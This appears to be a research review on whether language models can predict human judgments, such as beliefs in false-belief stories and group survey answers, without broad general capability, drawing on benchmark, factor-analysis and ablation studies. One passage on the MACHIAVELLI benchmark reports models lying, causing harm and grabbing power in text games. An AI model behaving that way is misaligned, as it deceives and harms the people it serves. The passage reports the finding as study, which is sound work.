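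Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four that answer directly on three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on one benchmark and slightly worse on another. Results were mixed on the third, HiToM, which uses stories about several people moving an object between rooms and containers, sometimes with deception. The hardest questions are about what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth believes. o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 84% at the lowest reasoning setting to 69% at the highest.

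| Models compared (reasoning / direct) | One person's belief | Four nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| o3 / GPT-4o | 91% / 69% | 47% / 38% |
| o4-mini / GPT-4o | 73% / 69% | 25% / 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 76% / 65% | 20% / 61% |
| Qwen3 8B, on / off | 68% / 67% | 21% / 37% |
| Qwen3 32B, on / off | 78% / 63% | 45% / 40% |

The reasoning model did better in every pair on questions about one person's belief, which are closest to the Sally and Anne task. This agrees with de Haan and colleagues. But on the deeply nested questions, the reasoning model did worse in three of the five pairs.

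Claude made no mistakes on de Haan and colleagues' true-or-false questions about beliefs nested up to five deep, so nesting alone doesn't explain the difference. HiToM also requires a model to track a long series of moves and choose from about 15 containers. When Gong and colleagues removed the list of options, R1's accuracy rose from 55% to 69%. They infer that reasoning models often try to justify one of the listed answers instead of working the problem out.

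The set-up may cause some of the harm. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 *tokens*, or word fragments, which is very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at that length, so many may have been cut off before reaching a conclusion. The cutoff would also help explain why Qwen3 8B improved from 48% to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning early and made it answer. It wouldn't so easily explain the smaller deficits on the other benchmark.

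The two studies are compatible because some reasoning helps with short stories that contain a trap, while long reasoning can go wrong on complicated puzzles, especially when its length is tightly limited. Gong and colleagues also note that R1 is clearly better than V3 at mathematics and programming but has no consistent advantage on these tests. If the length limit doesn't explain this, training in formal reasoning can improve some general abilities a good deal without making a model much better at understanding people.

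### What a pass or a failure says about separability

Passing a well-controlled false-belief test shows that a model can predict people in simple stories, but not that it uses a separate ability to do so. Kosinski found a correlation of 0.98 between models' scores on the two types of task and took it as a sign of a single underlying factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs. But the eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and the five smallest solved nothing. In such a mixed group, scores on almost any two difficult language tests would be highly correlated, whether or not the tests involved beliefs.

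The models that pass are also among the most generally capable. To show that prediction can exist without general capability, a model would have to pass these tests while doing badly on most other tests. Kosinski's small models and most of those in *SimpleToM* do not do this.

A strong model's failure is evidence of the opposite combination, general capability without good prediction of people. GPT-5 can do advanced mathematics, yet it often mispredicts what a shopper will do, much as some people of ordinary general ability reason poorly about beliefs. But the failure may come from an unfamiliar word, a misleading detail or a lack of time, and it may disappear in the next model. It also doesn't help someone trying to build a good predictor with few other abilities.

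False-belief tests of language models can't settle whether an AI system could predict human judgments without being generally capable, because all the models tested learned from huge amounts of general text, not only from human judgments.

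## Predicting how groups of people answer, and the general factor in AI scores

A story about Sally has one right answer, but people often disagree about real questions, such as whether a café should allow dogs. Predicting their judgment then means predicting how many of them will give each answer. Pollsters measure this with surveys, and some researchers hope language models could replace part of that work.

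In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested how well 45 models predict the way groups of people answer questions. They combined 20 existing datasets, with answers from people in more than 130 countries. Many of the questions come from opinion surveys. Others ask people to choose between two lotteries, settle a moral dilemma, rate a joke or answer a general-knowledge question. The model gets a multiple-choice question and a short description of the people who answered it, such as American workers on a crowdsourcing site, and estimates what percentage of them chose each option. The test has 7,167 questions about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

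### Scoring a prediction

SimBench measures error with the *total variation distance*. If $P_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$, and $Q_i$ is the share the model predicted, the distance is

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

This is the share of people that the prediction puts under the wrong answer. The score compares it with the error of a guess $U$ that gives every option an equal share:

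$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

A perfect prediction scores 100, and equal shares score 0. Here is one question with invented numbers.

| Should cafés allow dogs? | People | Equal shares | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, anywhere | 50% | 25% | 60% | 95% |
| Only outside | 30% | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Only guide dogs | 15% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| No | 5% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
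| Distance from people's answers | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Score | 100 | 0 | 67 | −50 |

Model B correctly identifies the most popular answer but scores −50 because it predicts almost no disagreement. Either model would suit a café owner who only wants to know what most customers prefer.

The formula is undefined when people split evenly, because the distance in the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance across all the questions in a dataset. If that average were 0.25, Model A would score 60 and Model B −80.

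### Size, reasoning and instruction tuning

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On average, it put 19% of people under the wrong answer, compared with 35% for a guess that gives every answer an equal share. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, and ten did worse than the equal-share guess. All of the models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may well do better.

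Bigger models generally made better predictions. The instruction-following versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 scored −0.2 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), 16.6 with 70 billion and 28.4 with 405 billion. Scores rose by about five points each time the size doubled, so each equal gain required adding more parameters than the last. There were exceptions, such as Google's Gemma 3, which did no better with 27 billion parameters than with 12 billion.

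Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 39.5 when it could reason before answering, slightly less than without it. OpenAI's o4-mini gained about one point from its higher reasoning setting. Of two other models prompted to think step by step, one lost about a point and the other barely changed. Hu and colleagues suspect that careful deliberation gives a model too rational a picture of people, who often answer by rule of thumb. On theory of mind tests, DeepSeek's R1 likewise gained no consistent advantage from its better formal reasoning.

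*Instruction tuning* had a more complicated effect. This is the further training that turns a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew. On a scale from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when people split evenly, the gain disappeared at about 0.8, and the base models did better on the most divided questions. For a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of roughly 76 to 24, which is not unusual.

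The likely reason is that the two kinds of training reward different things. Original training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something a person actually wrote, so it learns to spread its predictions over the things people might say. Instruction tuning rewards the answer raters like best, and the model becomes more certain. In a statistical breakdown of the overall effect, Hu and colleagues estimated that this narrowing subtracted 1.7 points. Other effects of tuning, probably including a better understanding of the instructions, added 6.5 points.

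Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come from how the researchers measured each type's predictions. They read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave each option, but asked tuned models to write down percentages. They chose the method that suited each type, and tuned models did far worse with the other one. Even if the method explains some of the difference, a developer who wants a model of human approval will probably start from an assistant, and an assistant is likely to exaggerate how much people agree.

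Scores also depended heavily on the subject. The best models reached about 60 on a survey of American opinion, but were worse at predicting people's choices between lotteries and in moral dilemmas. On questions about Machiavellian attitudes, conspiracy theories and jokes, even the best models often did worse than predicting equal shares for every answer. Hu and colleagues attribute part of this to training that discourages models from expressing such views. If they are right, the models may have learned more about cynics and conspiracy theorists than their answers show.

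Models predicted a particular group's answers less well than the whole population's, with the five best scoring 1.3 to 4.6 points lower. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they were, at 9.9 points, and was only 1.2 points for men or women. Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differed most, so the loss on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

### What eight models can show

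Hu and colleagues compared models' SimBench scores with their scores on five well-known benchmarks to see which other abilities are associated with predicting how people answer. They had the necessary scores for only eight models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with SimBench | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Hard questions in many academic subjects | 0.94 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
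| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Chatbot Arena | How often people prefer the model's answers | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.88 |

The intervals in the last column are not from the SimBench paper. They come from Fisher's transformation, a standard way to find the margin of error of a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ cases:

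$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For eight models, the standard error is 0.447, so the 95% interval extends 0.88 on either side of $z$. The correlation with mathematics gives $z = 0.52$ and an interval from −0.35 to 1.40. Converted back into correlations, the interval runs from −0.34 to 0.88.

The relationship with MMLU-Pro is therefore strong even at the low end of its interval. For mathematics, the true correlation with predicting people could be slightly negative or almost as high as the one for science. Eight models are too few to establish Hu and colleagues' conclusion that simulating people depends more on broad knowledge than on narrow skills such as advanced mathematics, though it is plausible. If the correlations of 0.94 and 0.48 came from two separate sets of eight models, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6%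 of the time. They come from the same models, so the proper test also depends on how strongly MMLU-Pro and mathematics scores correlate across those eight. The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because Fisher's method assumes independent cases, and language models share training data and methods.

Part of the correlation with knowledge arises because some SimBench questions involve predicting how many people know a fact. Knowing that Emily Dickinson was a poet, for example, helps in predicting how many people will know it. But only about 9% of the questions about broad populations are of this kind, so they can't explain most of the 0.94 correlation.

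Individual models offer some support for distinguishing mathematical ability from the ability to predict people. o4-mini was generally capable and very strong at mathematics for its time, but it scored 12 points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SimBench. No model in the results predicted people well while knowing little else. Even Centaur, a Llama model further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored only 8.5.

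### A general factor with few tests about people

MMLU-Pro is a single benchmark, so a high correlation with it could reflect either knowledge in particular or general capability, which researchers estimate from many benchmarks.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, compared with the 40% to 60% that the first factor typically explains in human intelligence tests. The benchmarks' correlations with this factor, called *loadings*, ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. The 75% is the average of the squared loadings.

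None of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model can predict people. They cover science, mathematics, programming, long documents, instructions and general academic knowledge. The closest is τ-Bench, in which a model helps a customer in a conversation. A model that misunderstands the customer will do badly, but the score depends on whether it completes the task. τ-Bench's loading was 0.82, near the low end. The 75% therefore describes how technical and academic abilities correlate, and doesn't show whether an ability to predict people would correlate with them.

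Competition mathematics had a loading of 0.87 on the general factor, and MMLU-Pro had one of 0.83. If SimBench were related to other tests only through this factor, it should correlate at least as strongly with mathematics as with MMLU-Pro. Its correlation was 0.48 with mathematics and 0.94 with MMLU-Pro. If that gap held up in a larger sample, predicting how groups of people answer would depend on something more specific than general capability, and broad knowledge is the most likely candidate.

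Earlier researchers did not always find a single factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). A general factor could still lie behind all three, because comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The three-factor model also fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, perhaps because the sample was small. In a larger study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

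The factor may also be getting weaker. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tracked it over time on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later ones. Krakauer connects the decline to models trained to reason at length, which pulled ahead on some tasks more than others. But the three periods contain only eight, seven and four models, and with four models even random scores would produce a large first factor. Krakauer acknowledges that the split in the last period can't be confirmed statistically.

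A factor also depends on which tests go into it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But for one version of one test, in which the model completes a pattern of shapes in a picture, the correlation was only 0.09. Ten models are too few to trust that number, but it illustrates how a "general" factor can miss an ability that nobody tested.

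Among these studies, Kearns comes closest to including human judgment. Its data cover 4,395 models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, and a few of the tasks are about what people think or like. In one, the model reads a short story and predicts whether a typical person would agree that one event caused another. In others, it recognises sarcasm, recommends a film based on films someone liked, or picks the funniest misspelling of a famous name.

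Performance on these tasks was related to model size or to performance on other tasks. Of all 19 tasks, the funny misspellings had the closest relationship with model size, which explained 52% of the differences between models, compared with 12% for a logic puzzle about who is lying. Kearns also predicted the best models' scores on each task from their results on the other 18. For the question of what a typical person would call a cause, this roughly halved the error of a prediction based on size alone. This ability therefore seems to go with other abilities even beyond what size would predict, but the task covers a very small piece of human judgment, with 187 questions that each have two possible answers.

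A study of 48 models also looked at theory of mind alongside pragmatics, which is understanding what people mean beyond their literal words. But most work on the general factor leaves such abilities out.

### Knowing what people think is wrong

Richard Ren and colleagues examined moral judgment and capability together in their 2024 study of *safetywashing*, their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They used the first factor of several dozen models' results on standard benchmarks to give each model a capability score, then checked which safety benchmark scores rose with capability.

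Many of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. These included two that developers use to measure alignment, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to open-ended questions. ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments, also closely tracked capability. A typical item describes something a person did and asks whether it was clearly wrong. ETHICS is therefore largely a test of predicting what most people would say, and more capable models were better at it.

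MACHIAVELLI gave a different result. It puts a model in text-based adventure games and counts how often it lies, causes harm or grabs power while pursuing a high score. More capable models did not reliably behave better in these games. So as models become more capable, they get better at predicting moral judgments, but they don't necessarily act on those judgments.

ETHICS scores also correlate with general capability, which is some further evidence against the idea that a model can predict human judgment without being generally capable. This correlation has the same weakness as the SimBench ones, because the models compared differ enormously in how much computing power and text were used to train them.

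### Scale as a common cause

Children with bigger feet know more words because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Scale can have a similar effect among language models, since training a larger model on more text usually improves nearly everything it does.

If scale is the only link between two abilities, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with scale. Suppose SimBench and MMLU-Pro each had a correlation of 0.97 with scale. Then scale alone would produce a correlation of 0.94 between them, which is exactly what Hu and colleagues found. With correlations of 0.90, it would produce only 0.81, and something else would have to account for the rest. The *partial correlation* estimates how closely abilities $x$ and $y$ would go together among models of the same scale $s$:

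$$r_{xy \cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xs}\,r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}$$

It is about zero in the first case and 0.68 in the second. We can't tell from the eight models which case is closer to the truth, because companies keep the sizes of many of their models secret.

Kearns could make a similar adjustment because the 4,395 models in the thesis are all open. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict. Size therefore explains some of why scores rise together, but much of the correlation remains. Scale in a broader sense may explain some of the rest, because models with the same number of parameters can learn from very different amounts of text.

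Another of the thesis's results is weaker evidence than it looks. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. In the model that Kearns prefers, which takes size into account, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. This suggests that the dominant factor only reflected size, but the preferred model also replaces the usual straight line between ability and test score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns used the curve but left size out, the two largest factors still accounted for 41% and 37%, so the curve was what broke up the dominant factor.

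Krakauer adjusted for release date instead, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first factor explained 90% of the variation before the adjustment and 77% after it. A general factor evidently remains after both kinds of correction, at least for academic and technical tests.

These corrections can also remove too much. Larger models know more, and knowledge probably helps them predict people. If so, comparing only models of the same size hides how much prediction depends on knowledge, because it removes most of the differences in knowledge. The subtraction that made Indian children's understanding of false beliefs look independent of their IQ had the same drawback. Neither an adjusted correlation near zero nor a high unadjusted one would settle whether a model could predict people without knowing much.

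Comparing versions of one model avoids much of this problem, because the size stays fixed. The 13-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 13.8 on SimBench. The score fell to −20.5 after a first round of instruction tuning on example answers, then rose to 9.4 after a further round based on another language model's preferences between pairs of answers. Such tuning normally leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so the ability to state what people think can apparently drop sharply and recover while much else stays the same. The drop may have more to do with writing sensible percentages than with knowledge of people, since only the tuned versions had to write them.

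Companies train nearly all of today's models on the same broad mixture of text, and those selling assistants have little reason to make one that is good at predicting people and bad at everything else. A more direct test would be to train several models of equal size on equal amounts of text, varying only the share that records people's opinions and choices. If the models trained on a larger share predicted people better but were worse at science and programming, the two abilities would be separable across systems.

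## Disabling parts of a language model

*Ablation* means disabling or overwriting chosen parts of a trained network to see which abilities suffer. It can help show whether two abilities use the same parts of a model, which correlations between different models' scores can't. A researcher with a copy of a language model can disable any part of it, repeat a test and then restore the part. Neuroscientists studying the same question in the brain have to rely largely on strokes and injuries, which often damage several areas at once.

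In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used ablation to test whether language models divide up their work as the human brain seems to. They gave 46 tasks to six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks were about grammar and word meaning, 20 about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine about how physical objects behave and nine about people.

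### Finding the neurons behind a task

A *neuron* in a language model is a unit that outputs a number, its *activation*, for each token of text. The six models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons each. To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues wrote *minimal pairs*, each made up of two nearly identical prompts with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". A neuron that responds differently to the two prompts may be involved in processing singular and plural.

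Many neurons respond differently without affecting the answer, so Han and colleagues used *attribution patching*, which also measures each neuron's influence. If $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $L$ is how strongly the model favours the right answer over the other one, the neuron's score is

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

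The last term, the neuron's influence, is the rate at which the model's preference changes when the neuron's activation changes. Suppose one neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its influence is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6. Another neuron might respond more strongly, with activations of 3.0 and 0.5, but have an influence of only 0.02. Its score is 2.5 × 0.02, or 0.05.

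The score estimates how the model's output would change if a researcher ran the first prompt but gave that neuron its activation from the second. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of more than a million neurons, whereas attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It assumes that each effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only roughly true.

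For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A program that grouped the tasks by these overlaps alone nearly reproduced the four domains.

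Two random lists of this length would share about 0.1% of their neurons. Tasks in different domains shared nearly 60 times as many, so the separation is far from complete.

### What happens without them

Han and colleagues then checked whether the neurons mattered. They took the neurons for one task, such as addition, and tested the model on another, such as multiplication. While the model worked on one multiplication problem, they set the addition neurons to the activations those neurons would have had on the alternative problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

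| Domain | Loss on its other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss when other domains' neurons are disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Several of those tasks are also closely related, such as addition in digits and addition in words. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

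Social neurons had the weakest effect on their own domain. Disabling the neurons for one social task lowered scores by 7.9 points on the other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074). Scores on the social tasks also fell by 3.7 points when Han and colleagues disabled neurons from other domains, and the difference between 7.9 and 3.7 could easily be chance (p = 0.146). The evidence that social neurons are distinct is therefore stronger from the overlap between tasks' neurons, where the difference was significant, than from the effects of disabling them.

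Overwriting activations in this way removes information and also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero in one of the six models, Qwen2.5 32B, performance on social tasks fell by 1.5 points rather than 5.6. The model could evidently do almost as well on these tasks without the neurons that looked most important for them.

One possible reason is that the social tasks have less in common with each other than the arithmetic tasks do. They overlapped by 8.6%, the lowest figure within any domain. This would fit results from humans, whose scores on different social tests barely correlate. Another possibility is that the models have several ways to work out the same social fact, so losing one does little harm.

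### How hard the social tasks are

The nine tasks ask for simple inferences about people. In each pair, a small change to the situation reverses the answer.

| What the model infers | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| A basic emotion | Ali won a competition: joyful | Ali lost: sad |
| An emotion about someone else's action | Ali praised Wei in front of the class: proud | Ali shamed Wei: ashamed |
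| An emotion, after two worked examples | Nobody came to Mei's party: sadness | Mei saw the northern lights: joy |
| A belief | Ali is in the bakery and sees the candle inside: believes it is there | Ali sees the candle outside: doubts it |
| A goal | Ali goes to the gym every day: exercise | Ali goes to the library: study |
| A kind of interaction | Ali is making Wei feel worse: coercing | Ali is making Wei feel better: helping |
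| A social role | Ali gives Wei orders: boss | Ali gets orders from Wei: subordinate |
| Whether an act is appropriate | Luca opened a sibling's package: no | Luca gave a friend some space: yes |
| Whether an act is moral | Ali let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake: no | Ali refused to lie for a friend who had done harm: yes |

These tasks are much simpler than judging a hard case. Even the belief task doesn't require recognizing a false belief, because Ali believes what he can see. Nearly everyone would give the same answers to the moral questions, and the model doesn't have to weigh competing considerations or predict how many people would disagree. Han and colleagues also looked for neurons using only items that the model already got right. Judging a malpractice case might use the same neurons, but these tasks don't show where a model would get the medical and legal knowledge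 it also needs.

### Could it all be vocabulary?

Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. The neurons might therefore be responding to the topic of the prompt, and the model might have no separate mechanism for reasoning about people.

To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million parameters. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both versions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-2 scored 77% on the language tasks, 9% on the social ones, 5% on the physical ones and 3% on the formal ones. It scored below chance on the last three because it usually chose the same answer for both versions. Its neurons separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not clearly separate those three from one another. Han and colleagues argue that GPT-2 has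 learned what social and physical words mean, so if topic alone produced the separation, GPT-2 should show it too.

One weakness of this argument is that GPT-2 responded almost the same way to both versions, so attribution patching had little to detect. A larger model could still sort prompts by topic in a way that GPT-2 doesn't.

Han and colleagues' direct test of the objection is stronger. They grouped the tasks by similarity of wording and meaning, using four measures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the best of these groupings scored 0.39, while the grouping based on neurons scored 0.78. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their text would predict, although this effect was much smaller with the best measure of sentence meaning. Topic probably explains only part of the separation.

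### Theory of mind, hints and moving objects

Even if a model has distinct neurons for social reasoning, they may also serve other abilities. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Someone who says "It's cold in here" may want the window closed, and working this out seems to require thinking about what the speaker wants.

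Tsvilodub and colleagues began by testing 48 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 22 sets of theory of mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. The models' average scores on the two kinds of questions had a correlation of 0.68, though scale could account for some of it. After allowing for size, they found that a model's theory of mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its score on general language tests did. But they sorted the models into only three size bands, and the smallest ran from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, so large differences in scale remained.

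The ablation experiments are more informative. Tsvilodub and colleagues adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's theory-of-mind network. They gave 20 models pairs of stories and looked for units whose activations differed between the two. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia moves them to a drawer. In the matching story, a transit agency changes a bus route after printing the schedule. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a belief. Another set kept the story the same and changed only the question, from what a player in a money game believes to how much money the player will have.

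Tsvilodub and colleagues disabled the most selective units, up to 1% of the total, by setting them to zero, and compared this with disabling an equal number of the least selective units. Disabling the theory of mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than the control did. This supports the idea that the two abilities rely on some of the same mechanisms.

Removing units that supposedly had nothing to do with theory of mind did roughly three quarters as much damage as removing the theory of mind units. On the scale of the study's statistical model, removing the theory of mind units lowered theory of mind scores by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in the control. Pragmatics scores fell by 0.30, only 0.07 more than in the control. Scores on general language tests did not clearly fall, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that pragmatics was affected more than language.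 The results also varied with the stories used to find the units. Removing units found with stories about communication, which should have mattered most for pragmatics, did not have the expected effect.

Removing the theory of mind units hurt *entity tracking*, the ability to keep track of things as a text describes changes to them, about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatics. Scores on other tests did not fall as consistently. Predicting where Tom will look for his keys requires keeping track of where they were when he left, so a unit can look specialised for beliefs when its function is more general. The driverless shuttle task raised much the same doubt about people.

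### A few parameters that many abilities need

Neurons are not the only parts that a researcher can change. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked at individual parameters. They estimated how sensitive a model's performance on false-belief stories was to each parameter $\theta_j$ by averaging a squared slope over $n$ training examples:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2$$

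Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on example $i$. A high $F_j$ means that a small change to parameter $j$ would have a large effect. Wu and colleagues listed the most sensitive parameters, removed from the list any that were also among the most sensitive for ordinary web text, and overwrote those that remained on it with an average value. They never overwrote more than 0.005% of the parameters in any part of a model.

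The damage was often large. On Kosinski's false-belief stories and their controls, Llama 3 8B's average score fell from 62% to 49%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 67% to 43%. Changing random parameters had no such effect. Wu and colleagues reported the most harmful setting they tried for each model, so these losses are probably somewhat exaggerated.

The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B improved from 88% to 96% on stories where Sam is wrong about what is in the bag, but fell from 41% to 17% on the version where Sam has looked inside. The models didn't simply lose an ability to reason about beliefs, since Llama seems to have answered more often as if Sam were mistaken, whatever the story said.

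The altered models were also worse at repeating a passage word for word, which Wu and colleagues used as a test of *contextual localisation*, or keeping track of where things are in a text. Most did worse on MMLU too, a broad test of academic knowledge and language understanding. Wu and colleagues damaged general language ability even though they had tried to spare it.

They trace the damage to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model decides which earlier tokens to use when processing the current one. Most of the models they tested track word order with *rotary position encoding*, which takes the lists of numbers that attention compares and rotates each by an angle that depends on its token's position. The sensitive parameters mostly affect those lists. Changing these parameters disrupted the encoding and sent some attention to the wrong tokens. Jamba, which doesn't use rotary encoding,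 scored 63% after the change, up from 62%.

This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who scored only neurons outside the attention mechanism, and only at the last token before the answer. Two abilities can use different neurons at that token and still depend on the same attention to the words of the story.

### Building a social expert

Developers can also try to create a social part rather than look for one in a finished model. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) started with small language models of about a billion parameters and made four copies of every layer. They intended the copies to become experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. At each layer, a small network called a *router* sends each token to one of the four copies.

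AlKhamissi and colleagues first trained the experts on only 3,055 worked examples, about a third of them social, including stories about beliefs, conversations with irony or hints, and questions about everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o had labelled each sentence of the answers with the expert that should handle it. They then trained the router on the same examples to choose experts by itself. Finally, they trained the whole system on 939,000 general examples with no labels. The division of labour persisted through this last stage, although nothing in the training required it.

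Removing an expert had different effects depending on which one it was:

- Without the language expert, scores on most tests fell to around chance. Difficult mathematics suffered less, probably because it consists largely of symbols.
- Without the logic expert, the model did much worse at mathematics.
- Without the social expert, it did slightly better at mathematics. On school word problems, the version based on Llama improved from 35% to 39%.
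- Without the world expert, it did worse on some knowledge questions and also on some social ones.

The model clearly doesn't need its social expert for mathematics, but it's harder to tell how much it needs that expert for understanding people. AlKhamissi and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the questions in two broad benchmarks by the expert they should need. GPT-4o classed film recommendations and a puzzle about who is lying as social, but put judgments about what caused an event under logic and moral scenarios under world knowledge. Those last two are closer to the human judgments that alignment methods have to predict. A standard method for finding theory of mind units also failed to identify the social expert, although AlKhamissi and colleagues note that they had only ten pairs of stories for it.

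Dividing the model this way had some benefits. On a benchmark of false-belief stories, the Llama version scored 59%, compared with 56% after ordinary training on the same data and 53% with experts assigned at random. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), an expanded version of the work, added a 3-billion-parameter model and found that the specialised models behaved more like people in a set of classic psychology experiments.

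Many large commercial models also contain experts, mainly because using only a few at a time makes the models cheaper to run. But these experts don't necessarily correspond to abilities. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports ablation tests on Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts for the router to choose from. Most of the experts' apparent specialisation disappeared in these tests.

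An easier way to get a social specialist is to train the model further, or just instruct it, without changing its structure. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made experts in six areas, including social processing, from each of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. To train a social expert, they used about 55,000 examples, including conversations and questions about social situations. To make one by prompting, they told the model to focus on things like emotions, intentions and beliefs.

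They then compared the experts with brain scans of 62 people listening to stories or reading. If specialisation makes the social expert's internal activity more social, that expert should predict activity in social brain areas better than the others do, and likewise for the other five. On average, matched experts ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the result was statistically significant in 12. The effect was usually modest, and specialisation hardly changed how well the models predicted activity across the whole brain.

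Giving the model an instruction worked about as well as training it. Sourati and colleagues infer that specialisation brings out structure the original model already had. If so, their social expert is a generally capable model focused on people, rather than one that has knowledge only of people. They also selected the trained experts partly for keeping their general language ability.

### Could the social part work alone?

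Finding distinct social neurons shows at most that two abilities can be separated inside a model. To make a model that predicts human judgment but can do little else, a developer would have to keep the social part and remove the rest. Most of these experiments instead disable the social neurons, which doesn't help produce such a predictor even if the model can still do algebra.

The last column of Han and colleagues' results is closer to what a developer needs. Disabling neurons from other domains lowered scores on the social tasks by only 3.7 points on average. But each test disabled the neurons for just one task, so the model kept nearly all of its other abilities. When Han and colleagues disabled more neurons, the top 5% in Qwen2.5 32B, the average loss on tasks in other domains rose to nearly 17 points. Removing formal and physical reasoning altogether might therefore lower scores on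 the social tasks by much more than 3.7 points.

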